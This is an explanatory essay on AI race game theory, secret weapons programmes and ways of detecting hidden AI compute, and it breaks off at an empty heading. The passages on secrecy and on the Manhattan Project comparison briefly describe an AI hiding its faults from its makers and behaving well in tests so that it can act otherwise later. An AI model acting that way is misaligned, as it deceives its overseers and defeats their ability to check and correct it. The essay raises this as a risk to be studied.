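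### An illustrative example

Suppose a leader values winning at 100, mutual restraint at 60, a rival's dominance at 20 and extinction at 0. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody can measure how a leader values these outcomes. Let *p* be the chance that a completed project kills everyone, and *q* the chance that the rival builds. Assume that if both build, each wins half the time and *p* stays the same, as it would if the first project to finish stopped the other.

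If the rival holds back, building is worth 100(1 − *p*) and restraint is worth 60. If the rival builds, building is worth 60(1 − *p*), because a survivor has an even chance of 100 or 20, and restraint is worth 20(1 − *p*). Weighting these cases by *q*, building pays when

1 − *p* > 60(1 − *q*) / (100 − 60*q*)

The table gives the break-even value of *p*, below which building is a better choice than restraint. The last two columns each change one assumption.

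| Chance that the rival builds (*q*) | Break-even *p* | If extinction is worth −1,000 | If each project adds its own risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.46 |
| 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

If *p* is below 0.40, a leader builds even when sure that the rival won't, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If *p* is above 0.40, the race is a stag hunt, and the leader's decision depends on how likely they think the rival is to build.

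Suppose a leader thinks a completed project has a 50% chance of killing everyone. If the rival is certain to hold back, building is worth 50 and restraint is worth 60, so the leader holds back. But if the leader thinks there is more than a one in three chance that the rival will build, the leader builds too. The leader is still just as afraid of extinction, but now expects to face much of the danger either way, and building at least offers a chance of winning. If both leaders reason like this, each can expect 30 instead of the 60 that mutual restraint would have given them.

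Suspicion can therefore cancel the fear of extinction, but never completely for a leader who is certain that any project would be fatal, because building is then worth nothing. The example also assumes that nobody finds and stops the project. A real chance of being found and stopped would make building less attractive.

### Would a worse catastrophe stop the race?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) makes the strongest case that the danger of catastrophe would not deter a race. In its model, two players compete to deploy AGI, the first takes nearly all the gains, and a failure ruins both equally. The loss from a failure is therefore the same whether a player comes first or second, so it cancels out when the player compares the two. In nuclear deterrence, a country that refrains from attacking normally survives, so a more destructive war is a stronger reason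 to wait.

Suppose deployment costs 1, has a 90% chance of being safe, and would otherwise cause a catastrophe costing 1,000. In Tan's equations, a player who fears coming second deploys if the prize is worth more than about 1.1. Deployment would make sense on its own expected gains and losses only if the prize were worth more than about 112. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", and it widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

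The value placed on extinction cancels out exactly only if the rival is sure to deploy (*q* = 1). Tan defends this assumption by modelling a race that is already under way, whereas Abraham and colleagues model the choice to enter one. In the table, lowering the value of extinction from 0 to −1,000 reduces the break-even *p* at *q* = 0.9 from 0.87 to 0.27, so even a 10% chance that the rival will hold back restores most of the deterrent effect of extinction. Tan also assumes that time spent on research makes AGI safer, so both sides would face better odds if they could wait than the comparison between going first and coming second suggests.

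Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026). In their model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none, but a state that pauses might still get superintelligence first. For two equally capable states competing for a winner-takes-all prize, with little uncertainty about whether superintelligence is achievable, their formulas imply two thresholds. Each state will pause if the other does once a catastrophe is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Above about 8.9 times, each pauses even if the other races. Between those values the race is a stag hunt, in which each state pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it expects the other to race.

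Restraint is harder when states are nearly equal, because a short sprint can then change who wins. When the gap is wide, the leading state pauses, but the one behind sees a chance to overtake it and so has an obvious motive for a secret programme. The model's weakest point is its assumption that a state that pauses could still win in complete safety, whereas a lasting ban would deny the prize to everyone. The paper by Roussel and colleagues has not yet been peer reviewed, and some of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

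### When two projects are more dangerous than one

A leader who joins a race may add to the danger, which weakens the excuse that everyone is at risk anyway. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a game in which each of two states gains 1 by starting a self-improving AI project, and each project causes an expected loss of *r* to both states. If the losses add up, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when *r* is 3/4. When *r* is 3/2, starting a project hurts the state that starts it more than it helps, so neither state should start one, whatever the other does.

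The answer changes if two projects are no more dangerous than one. With *r* still at 3/2, the game becomes a stag hunt, and a state whose rival has started might as well start too. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. If it is, one person's candle will burn it down, so a neighbour who sees candles next door gains nothing by sitting in the dark. Conitzer thinks people would get into this foolish situation mainly through habit, because they had always lit tiny candles safely and carried on when the shops had only huge ones.

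The last column of the table applies the same idea to the example, assuming that each completed project has an independent chance *p* of killing everyone. At *q* = 0.9, the break-even value falls from 0.87 to 0.58. If *p* is above two-thirds, a leader should hold back even when certain that the rival is building, because a second project would reduce the remaining chance of survival too much.

The more accurate version depends on why projects fail. A second project adds a lot of risk if projects fail through separate accidents, but little if they would all fail because nobody knows how to control superintelligence. Many of the people most worried about loss of control believe projects would fail for this shared reason, which is also the case in which suspicion most encourages racing. Conitzer expects the right model to lie in between.

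### When leaders disagree about the danger

One optimist can be enough to start a race. Suppose one leader puts *p* at 0.2 and the other puts it at 0.7, with the original payoffs. The optimist builds regardless of what the rival does. The cautious leader would hold back if the optimist were less than 71% likely to build, but can see that the optimist is almost certain to do so. Building is then worth 18 to the cautious leader and restraint is worth 6, so the cautious leader builds too, despite expecting a 70% chance of killing everyone. The cautious leader would also build if they mistakenly believed the rival was an optimist.

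Rival leaders may also each believe that their own project is the safer one. This gives each of them an extra reason to go first, even though at most one of them can be right. Tan calls this extra reason a "saviour premium" and finds the same reasoning in statements by the heads of leading AI companies. Suppose a leader thinks the home project has a 50% chance of killing everyone, and the rival's project 90%. With the original payoffs, the leader builds once the rival seems 29% likely to build, only slightly below the 33% threshold if both projects were equally dangerous. If extinction is worth −1,000, the threshold falls much further, from 96% to 69%. Fear of extinction made the leader much more reluctant to build in the earlier example, but here it is also a reason to build before a more careless rival does.

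### When progress is hidden

The analysis so far takes suspicion as given, although states can reduce it by watching each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that continuously adjust their speed while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. Both face a risk of disaster whenever the more advanced company gets ahead of safety knowledge. If the risk is low, only racing is stable. At intermediate levels, racing and mutual restraint are both stable. At high levels, constant racing is no longer stable, because the leading company can reduce the danger by slowing down. In Tan's model, by contrast, waiting does not change the risk from a rival's deployment.

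Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each company learns of the other's progress only after a delay. At intermediate risk, restraint now survives only if the delay is short enough, because a company that cheats can use a long delay to build a lead before the other responds. At high risk, restraint can survive any delay. But when progress is hidden, both companies could also end up racing at any level of risk, though Fudenberg and Koh use a less demanding test of stability for this case.

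The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model want profit and lose only future profits in a disaster, so the results may not carry over to governments. Fudenberg and Koh nevertheless think the results might apply to competition between the United States and China. The delay could be much longer for a state, because a company eventually has to release its model to earn money from it, while a secret programme can hide its progress until the system is finished.

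## Why hide the programme, and what do past secret programmes show?

Hidden progress makes a race harder to prevent. What a government must hide, and from whom, depends on why it wants secrecy. A government worried about theft may not mind if everyone knows its laboratory exists, as long as nobody gets the model weights, but one that is breaking a ban it has signed has to hide the laboratory itself.

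### Reasons for secrecy

The most obvious reason to hide a programme is to avoid an attack. Katzke and Futerman expect that a rival facing permanent defeat would want to strike before the project is finished, and it can't strike a project it doesn't know about. States that wanted nuclear weapons had the same problem. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) uses a political scientist's terms for how such states behave. A "hedging" state builds up its skills under the legal cover of a civilian programme and puts off the decision to make a weapon. A "hiding" state works in secret until it can reveal a finished arsenal. A "sprinting" state builds as fast as it can and accepts that others will see. A hiding state that fears exposure may start to sprint, so finding a secret programme can speed it up.

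Nuclear powers usually let others know about their weapons eventually, because a weapon can't deter an adversary who doesn't know it exists. But a government might never need to announce a superintelligence, since it could use the system for research or cyber operations while denying that it existed.

A state might also hide its programme to cheat on an agreement. If it left the agreement openly, the other members would probably start building too, but if it cheats, it can build alone while they hold back.

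Fear of theft also leads to secrecy inside the project. Managers divide the work into compartments and tell each person only what they need to know. This limits what a spy can learn, but it means fewer colleagues can notice a mistake.

Finally, leaders may want to avoid opposition at home. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, predicts that the heads of an AGI project will fear a public backlash and a shutdown. He expects them to tell the White House anyway, because a president who already knows will see a whistleblower as a traitor. He also expects the Chinese government to find out about the project whether or not the American public does. If he is right, the secrecy may mostly keep the project from the American public, even if its leaders justify it by pointing to foreign rivals.

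### Does secrecy make the project more dangerous?

Kokotajlo writes mainly about an American company that reaches AGI with the White House's knowledge, but much of his argument also applies to a state laboratory. He guessed that companies typically announced a new capability three to nine months after they first had it. He expected leaders to keep AGI secret for longer, which would be easier because AI could do research that once required more people. Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for checking whether the newest systems were trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to act on. The White House could bring in outside experts, but each one would increase the risk of a leak.

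A small team might cope with faults that a system doesn't try to hide. Kokotajlo worries more about a system that tries to hide its faults from its makers. He thinks a single failure of this kind could be catastrophic once the system is more capable than its makers and has wide access to their computers. The people in charge would also have a motive to believe good news, because otherwise they would have to admit that they had been taking enormous risks.

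He used to believe the opposite, that openness would intensify the race and help whoever cut corners on safety to win. He changed his mind because he decided rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway. He says he is not confident in his new position.

The case against openness is strongest for the models and methods themselves. Allison and Herzog warn that language models trained on scientific literature could guide inexperienced staff through the steps of making a nuclear weapon, providing knowledge that once had to come from skilled people. Publishing a method for training superintelligence could be worse, because nobody could withdraw it and anyone with enough chips could use it, including people with no interest in safety.

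Kokotajlo's compromise avoids part of this problem by withholding the weights. Companies would publish their systems' scores on capability tests and a "safety case", a written argument that the system is safe. They would also give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models they use internally. He thinks this would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to safety. However, a convincing safety case might have to explain how the company trained the system, which a rival would want to know. The company could show that part only to a few outsiders with security clearance, but then few people could check it.

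A state that is cheating on a ban can't accept this compromise, because publishing a safety case would reveal that it was cheating. Its project would have the fewest outside checks, and its staff would have nobody abroad to ask for help if something went wrong.

### Four secret weapons programmes

Past programmes show that large projects can stay secret for years, but that different audiences find out at different times. The table compares the American atomic bomb project, the Soviet biological weapons programme, and the nuclear programmes of Iraq and Libya.

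| | Manhattan Project | Soviet biological weapons | Iraq | Libya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise broken | None | Biological Weapons Convention | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Size | Nearly 130,000 people at its peak | Up to 65,000 people | Several thousand people | Small, with mostly imported equipment |
| Time hidden | Three years from the public, less from the Soviet Union | Seventeen years after signing the ban | About ten years | About twenty years |
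| What exposed it | The US government's own announcement | Defectors | Inspections after a lost war | Its foreign suppliers, then its own announcement |
| What followed | A nuclear arms race | Russian admissions, while some work continued | Disarmament and stronger inspections | Disarmament |

The United States had made no promise not to build an atomic bomb, but it still hid the Manhattan Project from its wartime enemies and, according to Kokotajlo, from Congress, which the project's leaders feared would cut off the money. The project cost nearly $2 billion at the time, and Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project* shows that staff and spending both peaked around 1944. President Roosevelt never told his vice-president, Harry Truman, about the bomb. According to The Nation (2025), the physicist Leo Szilard later objected that secrecy had given the public no chance to debate an irrevocable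 decision.

The Manhattan Project's secrecy failed against the Soviet Union, which had spies at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. Security officers listened to telephone calls and read the mail, but Wellerstein (2015) points out in *Why spy?* that they caught no spies there. The spies went undetected for the first five years of the atomic age, and by then the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb. Although the project hid its 130,000 people from the American public, it could not keep its methods from Soviet intelligence. It also had the help of wartime censorship, which a peacetime programme in a democracy would lack.

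The Soviet biological weapons programme is the clearest case of cheating on a ban. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids states to develop or produce biological weapons and took effect in 1975. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Federation of American Scientists, 2012) describes a massive expansion of the programme beginning at the same time. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. *Bioweapons from Russia* (Issues in Science and Technology) counts nearly 50 institutes and production plants that worked under civilian cover, plus five military sites.

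Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy director, oversaw about 32,000 employees at 40 facilities. Only 1,000 to 2,000 of them were scientists with expertise in deadly pathogens, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Even a fatal accident did not settle what was going on. When anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 64 people, the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in the 1990s.

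Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's main research institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989 and revealed that the programme was ten times as large as American or British intelligence had estimated. Alibek defected in 1992 and supplied more detail. But even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to know how Soviet leaders had made the main decisions. A defector may therefore be able to describe a secret programme's buildings and products without knowing what the government plans to do with them.

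Western governments were slow to publicise what Pasechnik had told them. Zilinskas notes that a British newspaper first identified him in 1994, five years after he defected. The treaty had no inspectors of its own, and the programme continued under the Russian government into at least the 1990s. Discovery did not immediately stop the work, which weakens the idea that detection alone would deter a similar AI programme.

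Iraq had promised not to build nuclear weapons and had accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear agency. The inspectors mainly checked the sites and materials Iraq had declared, while Iraq worked secretly at other sites with equipment bought abroad. Allison and Herzog say the inspection system largely missed the programme until 1991. That year Iraq lost the Gulf War and had to admit inspectors with much greater powers. Inspectors learned more after August 1995, when Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan and Iraq handed over documents it had withheld.

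States responded by agreeing on the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA broader inspection rights in countries that consent to it. Iraq's record of deception also made its later denials hard to believe. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded, partly because they thought Iraq still had weapons programmes that it had in fact abandoned. A state that once hid a superintelligence programme might have the same trouble proving that it had stopped.

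Libya had signed the same treaty, but from the early 1980s it hid nuclear work from the inspectors. It bought much of its equipment from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Fewer Libyans therefore had to know how to build the equipment, but foreign salesmen knew about the programme. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and in December Libya announced that it would give up the programme. Eight years later, rebels supported by NATO air strikes overthrew its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. Other rulers could conclude that giving up a secret weapons programme is dangerous.

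These cases suggest no simple link between a programme's size and its secrecy. The largest programme stayed hidden from its own public, while one of the smallest came to light through its suppliers. Civilian cover helped the Soviet Union, and a commercial data centre could provide similar cover for an AI programme. The old programmes needed thousands of people, any of whom might talk, but an AI programme might need fewer because its own systems could do much of the work. Its purpose would also be harder to infer from its product, since the same model could help design drugs or run a cyberattack.

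Allison and Herzog find that detection has tended to improve in bursts after crises. The discovery of Iraq's secret programme led to stronger inspections, and the discovery of Khan's network led to better analysis of trade and shipping. Inspectors could learn from these failures because the programmes they had missed were not decisive. If they missed a programme that built superintelligence, they might not be able to correct the failure afterwards.

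### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

The Manhattan Project also produced the best-known case of a small secret group assessing a risk to everyone. In the summer of 1942, a few physicists were discussing bomb designs at Berkeley when Edward Teller asked what an atomic explosion would do to the air. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain that the group feared the heat might make nitrogen nuclei fuse with each other, or with hydrogen from water vapour. If each fusion released enough energy to cause more, the reaction could spread through the atmosphere.

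J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon head Los Alamos, took a train to see Arthur Compton, director of the project's Chicago laboratory. Compton later recalled that the two agreed they needed to do more experiments. Meanwhile, Hans Bethe calculated whether the reaction could happen. In a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe says he found it "just incredibly unlikely" and quickly convinced Teller and Oppenheimer. Emil Konopinski then did a more thorough calculation at Los Alamos. Teller later credited him with settling the question, according to Time's *The Work of Many Men*.

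Fusion can spread through air only if the hot air gains energy faster than it loses it. Fusion adds energy, but electrons in the hot air give off X-rays, which carry energy away through the transparent atmosphere. Konopinski and his colleagues chose pessimistic numbers. For example, they assumed that every fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts, the most energy they thought a common reaction could supply. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment for Pacing the Frontier*, a 2026 post that works through their report, says they found that even at extreme temperatures, air would lose energy at least 1.6 times as fast as it gained it. A bomb also could not heat a large enough volume of air to those temperatures.

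Before the Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion, on 16 July 1945, the physicists had strong calculations but no measurements of how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote their formal report after the test, in 1946. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but called for more work because the argument was complex and lacked experimental support. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory took the measurements in the 1950s and found fusion even less likely than the report had assumed. For security reasons, nobody directly told them why the data mattered.

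People who were involved described their confidence differently. Bethe wrote in a 1976 reply that "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible", as quoted in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. David Hawkins, the project's official historian, wrote in his 1947 history that "science and common sense" had assured the impossibility of ignition, as quoted in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. But according to Daniel Ellsberg, Hawkins told him the calculations had never shown a zero chance before Trinity. Ellsberg is quoted in *When Scientists Gambled with Mankind's Destruction* (2018), a blog post about his book *The Doomsday Machine*. Both of Hawkins's accounts can be true if known physics ruled out ignition but the calculations might have contained a mistake.

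The popular claim that Compton accepted a three-in-a-million chance of destroying the world is poor evidence of what risk the project's leaders accepted. The figure comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, and Horgan gives it as one in three million. Bethe said Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Nautilus also questions how much of her interview took place, because many of the quotations closely match Compton's own memoir. Compton's remark about preferring slavery under the Nazis also appears in Buck's article. Enrico Fermi's offer to take bets on ignition is also poor evidence, since Bethe remembered it as a joke to relieve tension.

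At least two senior figures outside the group of theorists knew about the danger. Compton had heard of it in 1942 but, according to Bethe, never saw the calculations that answered it. James Conant, who helped run the government's wartime research, also knew. He wrote in his *Notes on the "Trinity" Test Held at Alamogordo Bombing Range*, the day after the test, that the flash lasted so long he thought the atmosphere had ignited. General Leslie Groves, the project's commander, and Vannevar Bush, another leading science official, were also at the site, but Conant did not record whether anyone had told them about the danger. According to the blog post about Ellsberg's book, there is no record of scientists telling any president, though that does not prove nobody did.

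In Germany, the head of state did hear of a similar fear. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might continue without limit and did not get a clear answer. Speer wrote that Hitler disliked the idea of turning the Earth into "a glowing star". According to Nautilus, Germany failed to pursue the bomb seriously because its scientists doubted that they could finish one in time to affect the war, not because of this fear.

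### Where the comparison with AI holds

In 2026 Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared AI competition with China to the physicists' decision to carry out the test. According to the post about his comment, however, the physicists were not gambling, because they had already found that the atmosphere would not ignite. The post is mostly right about the physics, although it gives less weight to the missing measurements.

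The comparison works better for how people made the decision. A few insiders judged a risk to everyone without the public's knowledge, and fear of a rival encouraged them to continue. Bunk's *How do you end up nervously joking about maybe ending the world?* notes that scientists started the project because they feared a German bomb, but Germany had surrendered by the time of the Trinity test. An AI programme could also outlast the reason for starting it, especially if secrecy kept outsiders from asking whether that reason still applied.

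The comparison fails because the physicists could choose pessimistic values for the uncertain numbers and still show that the reaction would die out. Kokotajlo points out that nobody has equivalent laws for predicting what goals an AI will develop from its training, or a reliable way to measure those goals afterwards. An AI could also behave well during a test in order to do something else later. One safe test wouldn't settle the matter either, since each more capable system could bring new dangers. A secret AI team could therefore be as careful as the Manhattan Project scientists and still get the wrong answer.

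### Programmes nobody found

The four cases can't show how often secret programmes are discovered, because historians can only study the ones they know about. Suppose ten governments run hidden programmes and outsiders eventually discover six. A historian looking only at those six would conclude that every programme is discovered. The average time to discovery would also be misleading, because it would leave out the four programmes still hidden.

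Some secret programmes are documented only because a government chose to disclose them. South Africa built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them and announced this in 1993. Foreign governments had suspected it of seeking a bomb, but without the announcement they might never have known how far it had got.

The known cases may also exaggerate the importance of defectors, since a programme that loses no insiders is more likely to remain secret. Small efforts that governments abandoned early are probably missing too. On the other hand, some leaders may have decided against a programme because they expected to be caught, and those decisions leave few traces. We therefore can't use the known cases to estimate how likely a new programme is to be discovered, although they can show how secret programmes come to light.

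## How could other states find a hidden programme?

A superintelligence programme needs chips, a building to house them, electricity, money and people, and any of these can reveal it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check whether states are keeping to a ban on advanced AI research. Eight of them target covert projects: whistleblowers, intelligence gathering on known suspects, intelligence gathering to find unknown ones, interviews, international search warrants and inspections, orders from leaders to comply, lie detection, and sting operations. Most of the others apply to laboratories and data centres that a state has declared.

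Scher starts from a draft treaty that he and his colleagues at MIRI published as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), so he assumes that states have agreed to let inspectors in. No state has yet done this for AI. Without a treaty, other states could still use satellites, spies, trade records and defectors, which don't require the suspected state's permission.

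### Chip production and sales

Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Because there are so few factories to watch, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, advise states to track the chips instead of searching for secret data centres. They think such data centres may be hard to spot, and that several small ones could increasingly work together as one.

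Tracking compares the number of chips made with the number that can be accounted for. Suppose factories have shipped 1,000,000 chips, inspectors count 970,000 in declared data centres, and owners can prove that they scrapped 20,000. That leaves 10,000 unexplained. Investigators would know that chips were missing even if they had no idea where to look, but they wouldn't know whether the cause was a secret laboratory or bad paperwork. Counting errors also grow with the total. If the world had 10 million chips, a 1% error would be 100,000 chips, enough for a large cluster.

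Sales records are weaker evidence because they show who first bought a chip, who may not be its final user. A June policy brief by the Washington think tank FDD (2026) described how Chinese companies could obtain American chips through subsidiaries abroad. Nobody knew how many chips had reached them this way, but orders to Southeast Asia, where many of the subsidiaries are, had surged. The US Commerce Department let companies that had bought controlled equipment without a licence keep using it for the time being. Most of these buyers were presumably ordinary businesses, and a state trying to hide its purchases would be harder to trace.

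Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes American rules from January 2026 that require chipmakers to verify who their customers are and prove that those customers verify their own customers. A country with its own chip factories is harder to monitor, because its government controls the records. Other states would need auditors inside the factories, or have to estimate production from the machines and materials the factories import.

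A state would struggle to evade chip controls by training on ordinary computers. According to Astral Codex Ten, the largest successful training run spread across separate locations has reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model, and it used AI chips. Training one leading model on consumer devices would take an estimated 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, which no government could use in secret.

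### Where the 98.5% estimate comes from

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and other forecasters released in July 2026, proposes an agreement called Plan A, under which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Neither government trusts the other, so each has to know where the other's chips are. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports the forecasters' estimate that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing AI chips. The blog's author wrote some of Plan A's text.

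The method begins with large data centres, which hold most of the chips and use as much electricity as power plants produce. Investigators would trace the remaining chips through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The governments would then move these chips to licensed sites that both sides could inspect, and auditors at the factories would make sure that new chips went there too. Rodriguez and Cox give a similar figure in a summary of Plan A, where about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that states could declare. The estimate therefore depends heavily on AI chips staying concentrated in a few places.

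It also depends on how many chips a government could set aside before the agreement began. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the forecasters' estimate that a competent Chinese effort starting one year ahead could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The top of that range is close to the 1.5% that Plan A leaves unlocated, so Plan A's figure of 98.5% located looks more like a cautious estimate than a central one. However, the forecasters see a one in five chance that the true value lies outside their range.

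The calculation assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently. A government that foresaw an agreement three years ahead would have longer to prepare, and gaps like the one FDD described would make customer records less useful. But the range counts only unambiguous evidence, and American intelligence might strongly suspect a programme well before finding any. The forecasters disagreed while making the estimate and say they remain substantially uncertain. Trying to find all the AI chips in one large country would be a useful test, but nobody has done it.

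Even a small share of the world's chips can be a large number. The comment gives the forecasters' median estimate for a secret project as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before accounting for the chance that someone later finds it. What a project could do with that much compute is a separate question from whether anyone would find it.

### Inspecting declared data centres

Inspectors at a declared data centre can count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Future chips might also report their location. A trusted server would send a chip a message and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel there and back. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret digital key, and Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted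 the key could fake the chip's location.

Inspectors who know where the chips are still need to find out what they are being used for. They could do this by compute accounting, which means comparing the work a data centre reports with the most it could have done. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm 7 million of them, the operator has at most 200,000 left for anything else. To check the reports, inspectors could rerun a sample of the jobs in a data centre that both countries trust, but no such data centre exists yet.

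*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of checks on whether projects that use thousands of chips for months follow agreed rules. The three technical layers use security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data travelling between chips, and sensors that measure such things as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress, but the other layers could start with little preparation.

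*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from Oxford, reaches a more optimistic conclusion: states could verify many agreements without speculative new technology. Scher and Thiergart's work helps explain the difference. Most of the mechanisms they studied still need years of development, but they note that physical access can often replace missing technology. If a government lets foreign inspectors walk through its data centres and count chips, other states need less specialised equipment to check compliance than if it refuses.

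None of this would find a site that a state hasn't declared. Iraq's nuclear programme escaped inspectors partly for that reason. Inspections could still catch a hidden team that has only a few chips of its own and tries to do its final training on a large declared cluster. Scher suggests reviewing the code of every training run on these clusters for unfamiliar methods. This would not catch a team with a large secret cluster.

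### Electricity, heat and satellites

Other states can use a known cluster to estimate how much power a hidden one would need. In 2025, xAI's Colossus cluster in Memphis had about 200,000 chips and needed about 300 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. That is roughly twice the 700 watts an H100 chip uses by itself, because the site also has to power cooling and other equipment. The table applies the same ratio to clusters of other sizes.

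| Chips | Estimated power | Roughly the same as |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12 kilowatts | A home charger for an electric car |
| 1,000 | 1.5 megawatts | 1,250 American homes |
| 10,000 | 15 megawatts | 12,500 American homes |
| 200,000 | 300 megawatts | 250,000 American homes |
| 1.5 million | 2,250 megawatts | Two large nuclear reactors |

These figures are probably too high for newer hardware, since each generation of chips tends to do more computing per watt. A project with 1.5 million H100-equivalents might therefore need well under two reactors' worth of power. It would still use as much power as a large industrial site, and someone would have to build the power supply.

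Almost all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat, so a 300-megawatt data centre must remove about 300 megawatts of heat. Satellites can photograph the cooling equipment, power lines and construction work, and infrared sensors may detect some of the heat. But neither photographs nor heat readings can show whether the computers are training a superintelligence or serving an online shop. Baker and colleagues count satellite images among the less robust methods, useful as a supplement to their six layers.

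False alarms are a problem too. Suppose a country has 1,000 large industrial sites, two of which are secret AI data centres. If analysts flag 90% of the AI data centres and 5% of the other sites, they can expect to flag about 52 sites, only about two of them real. That list would help them decide where to send inspectors or spies, but it would be far too unreliable to justify an accusation, let alone an air strike.

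### Research too small to detect

The bottom end of the table is the most worrying, because useful research can require very few chips. Scher cites a 2025 analysis by his colleague Barnett, which found that researchers had developed about half of the algorithmic improvements behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less than 8 H100-equivalents of computing power. Eight H100s fit in a single server and would cost $320,000 at the price Astral Codex Ten gives, $40,000 each. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size in the world.

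The threshold was about 10²¹ operations in total. Eight H100s running at 40% of their rated speed would perform that many in less than four days, so inspectors could not assume that a small laboratory needed years of continuous computing to discover something important.

However, people in the industry report that many ideas that do well in small experiments fail in larger ones. Scher also cites research showing that the benefit of several of the most important improvements depends on the scale of training. To find out whether its ideas worked on a powerful model, a team would have to run larger experiments, which need more chips and so are easier to find. Barnett's finding also concerns individual improvements, and a team that could discover half of them on one server could not necessarily build the finished model there.

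In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one critic worries that researchers will find a method efficient enough to make an AI superhumanly capable on modest hardware, so that controlling the large data centres would not be enough. Another participant replies that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on scale and compute. If the critic is right, the programme that other states most need to find might leave little physical trace, and those states would have to find the people involved or their records.

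### Intelligence, money and hiring

Intelligence agencies can read messages, recruit informants and break into computers. These methods can reveal what photographs can't, such as a minister's order to build superintelligence or an engineer's account of a test. Scher considers it fairly straightforward to watch known laboratories and researchers. He expects unknown projects to be harder to find than nuclear or chemical weapons programmes were, because chips and data centres are the only ingredients of AI research that leave a notable physical trace.

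Arms control treaties have made some of this spying easier. From SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010, the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, let each other use their own satellites and other technical means to monitor compliance, and promised not to interfere. An AI treaty could include a similar promise. Proving what the spying found would still be difficult, because a government that releases a recording may also reveal how it was made, and Baker and colleagues note that other countries find national intelligence hard to check. After the mistaken claims about Iraq in 2003, many would want more than an assurance that the evidence exists.

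Financial records can show who is buying or renting chips and hiring researchers. At $40,000 each, 10,000 H100s would cost $400 million, not including the building. That is a lot for a private group to hide, but a government can spread it across a defence budget that outsiders never see in detail. It is also hard to tell what an unexplained payment was for.

Hiring may be more revealing, because few people can advance the most capable AI. Scher estimates that there are thousands or tens of thousands of them. If twenty left their jobs, stopped publishing and moved to the same city, an intelligence agency would have reason to investigate. The IAEA already collects scientific literature as part of its nuclear checks, and an AI inspectorate could do the same. Scher guesses that criminalising the research would reduce the worldwide effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. This could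 make recruits scarcer, although a government running a secret project could promise them protection from prosecution.

Hiring will become a weaker clue if AI takes over more of the research. A secret project would then need fewer people, whose resignations, conference attendance or conversations with family could expose it. Scher thinks that once AI can do most AI research, a secret project may need only compute, and that small models will be considerably harder to detect than human researchers.

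### Interviews and short-notice inspections

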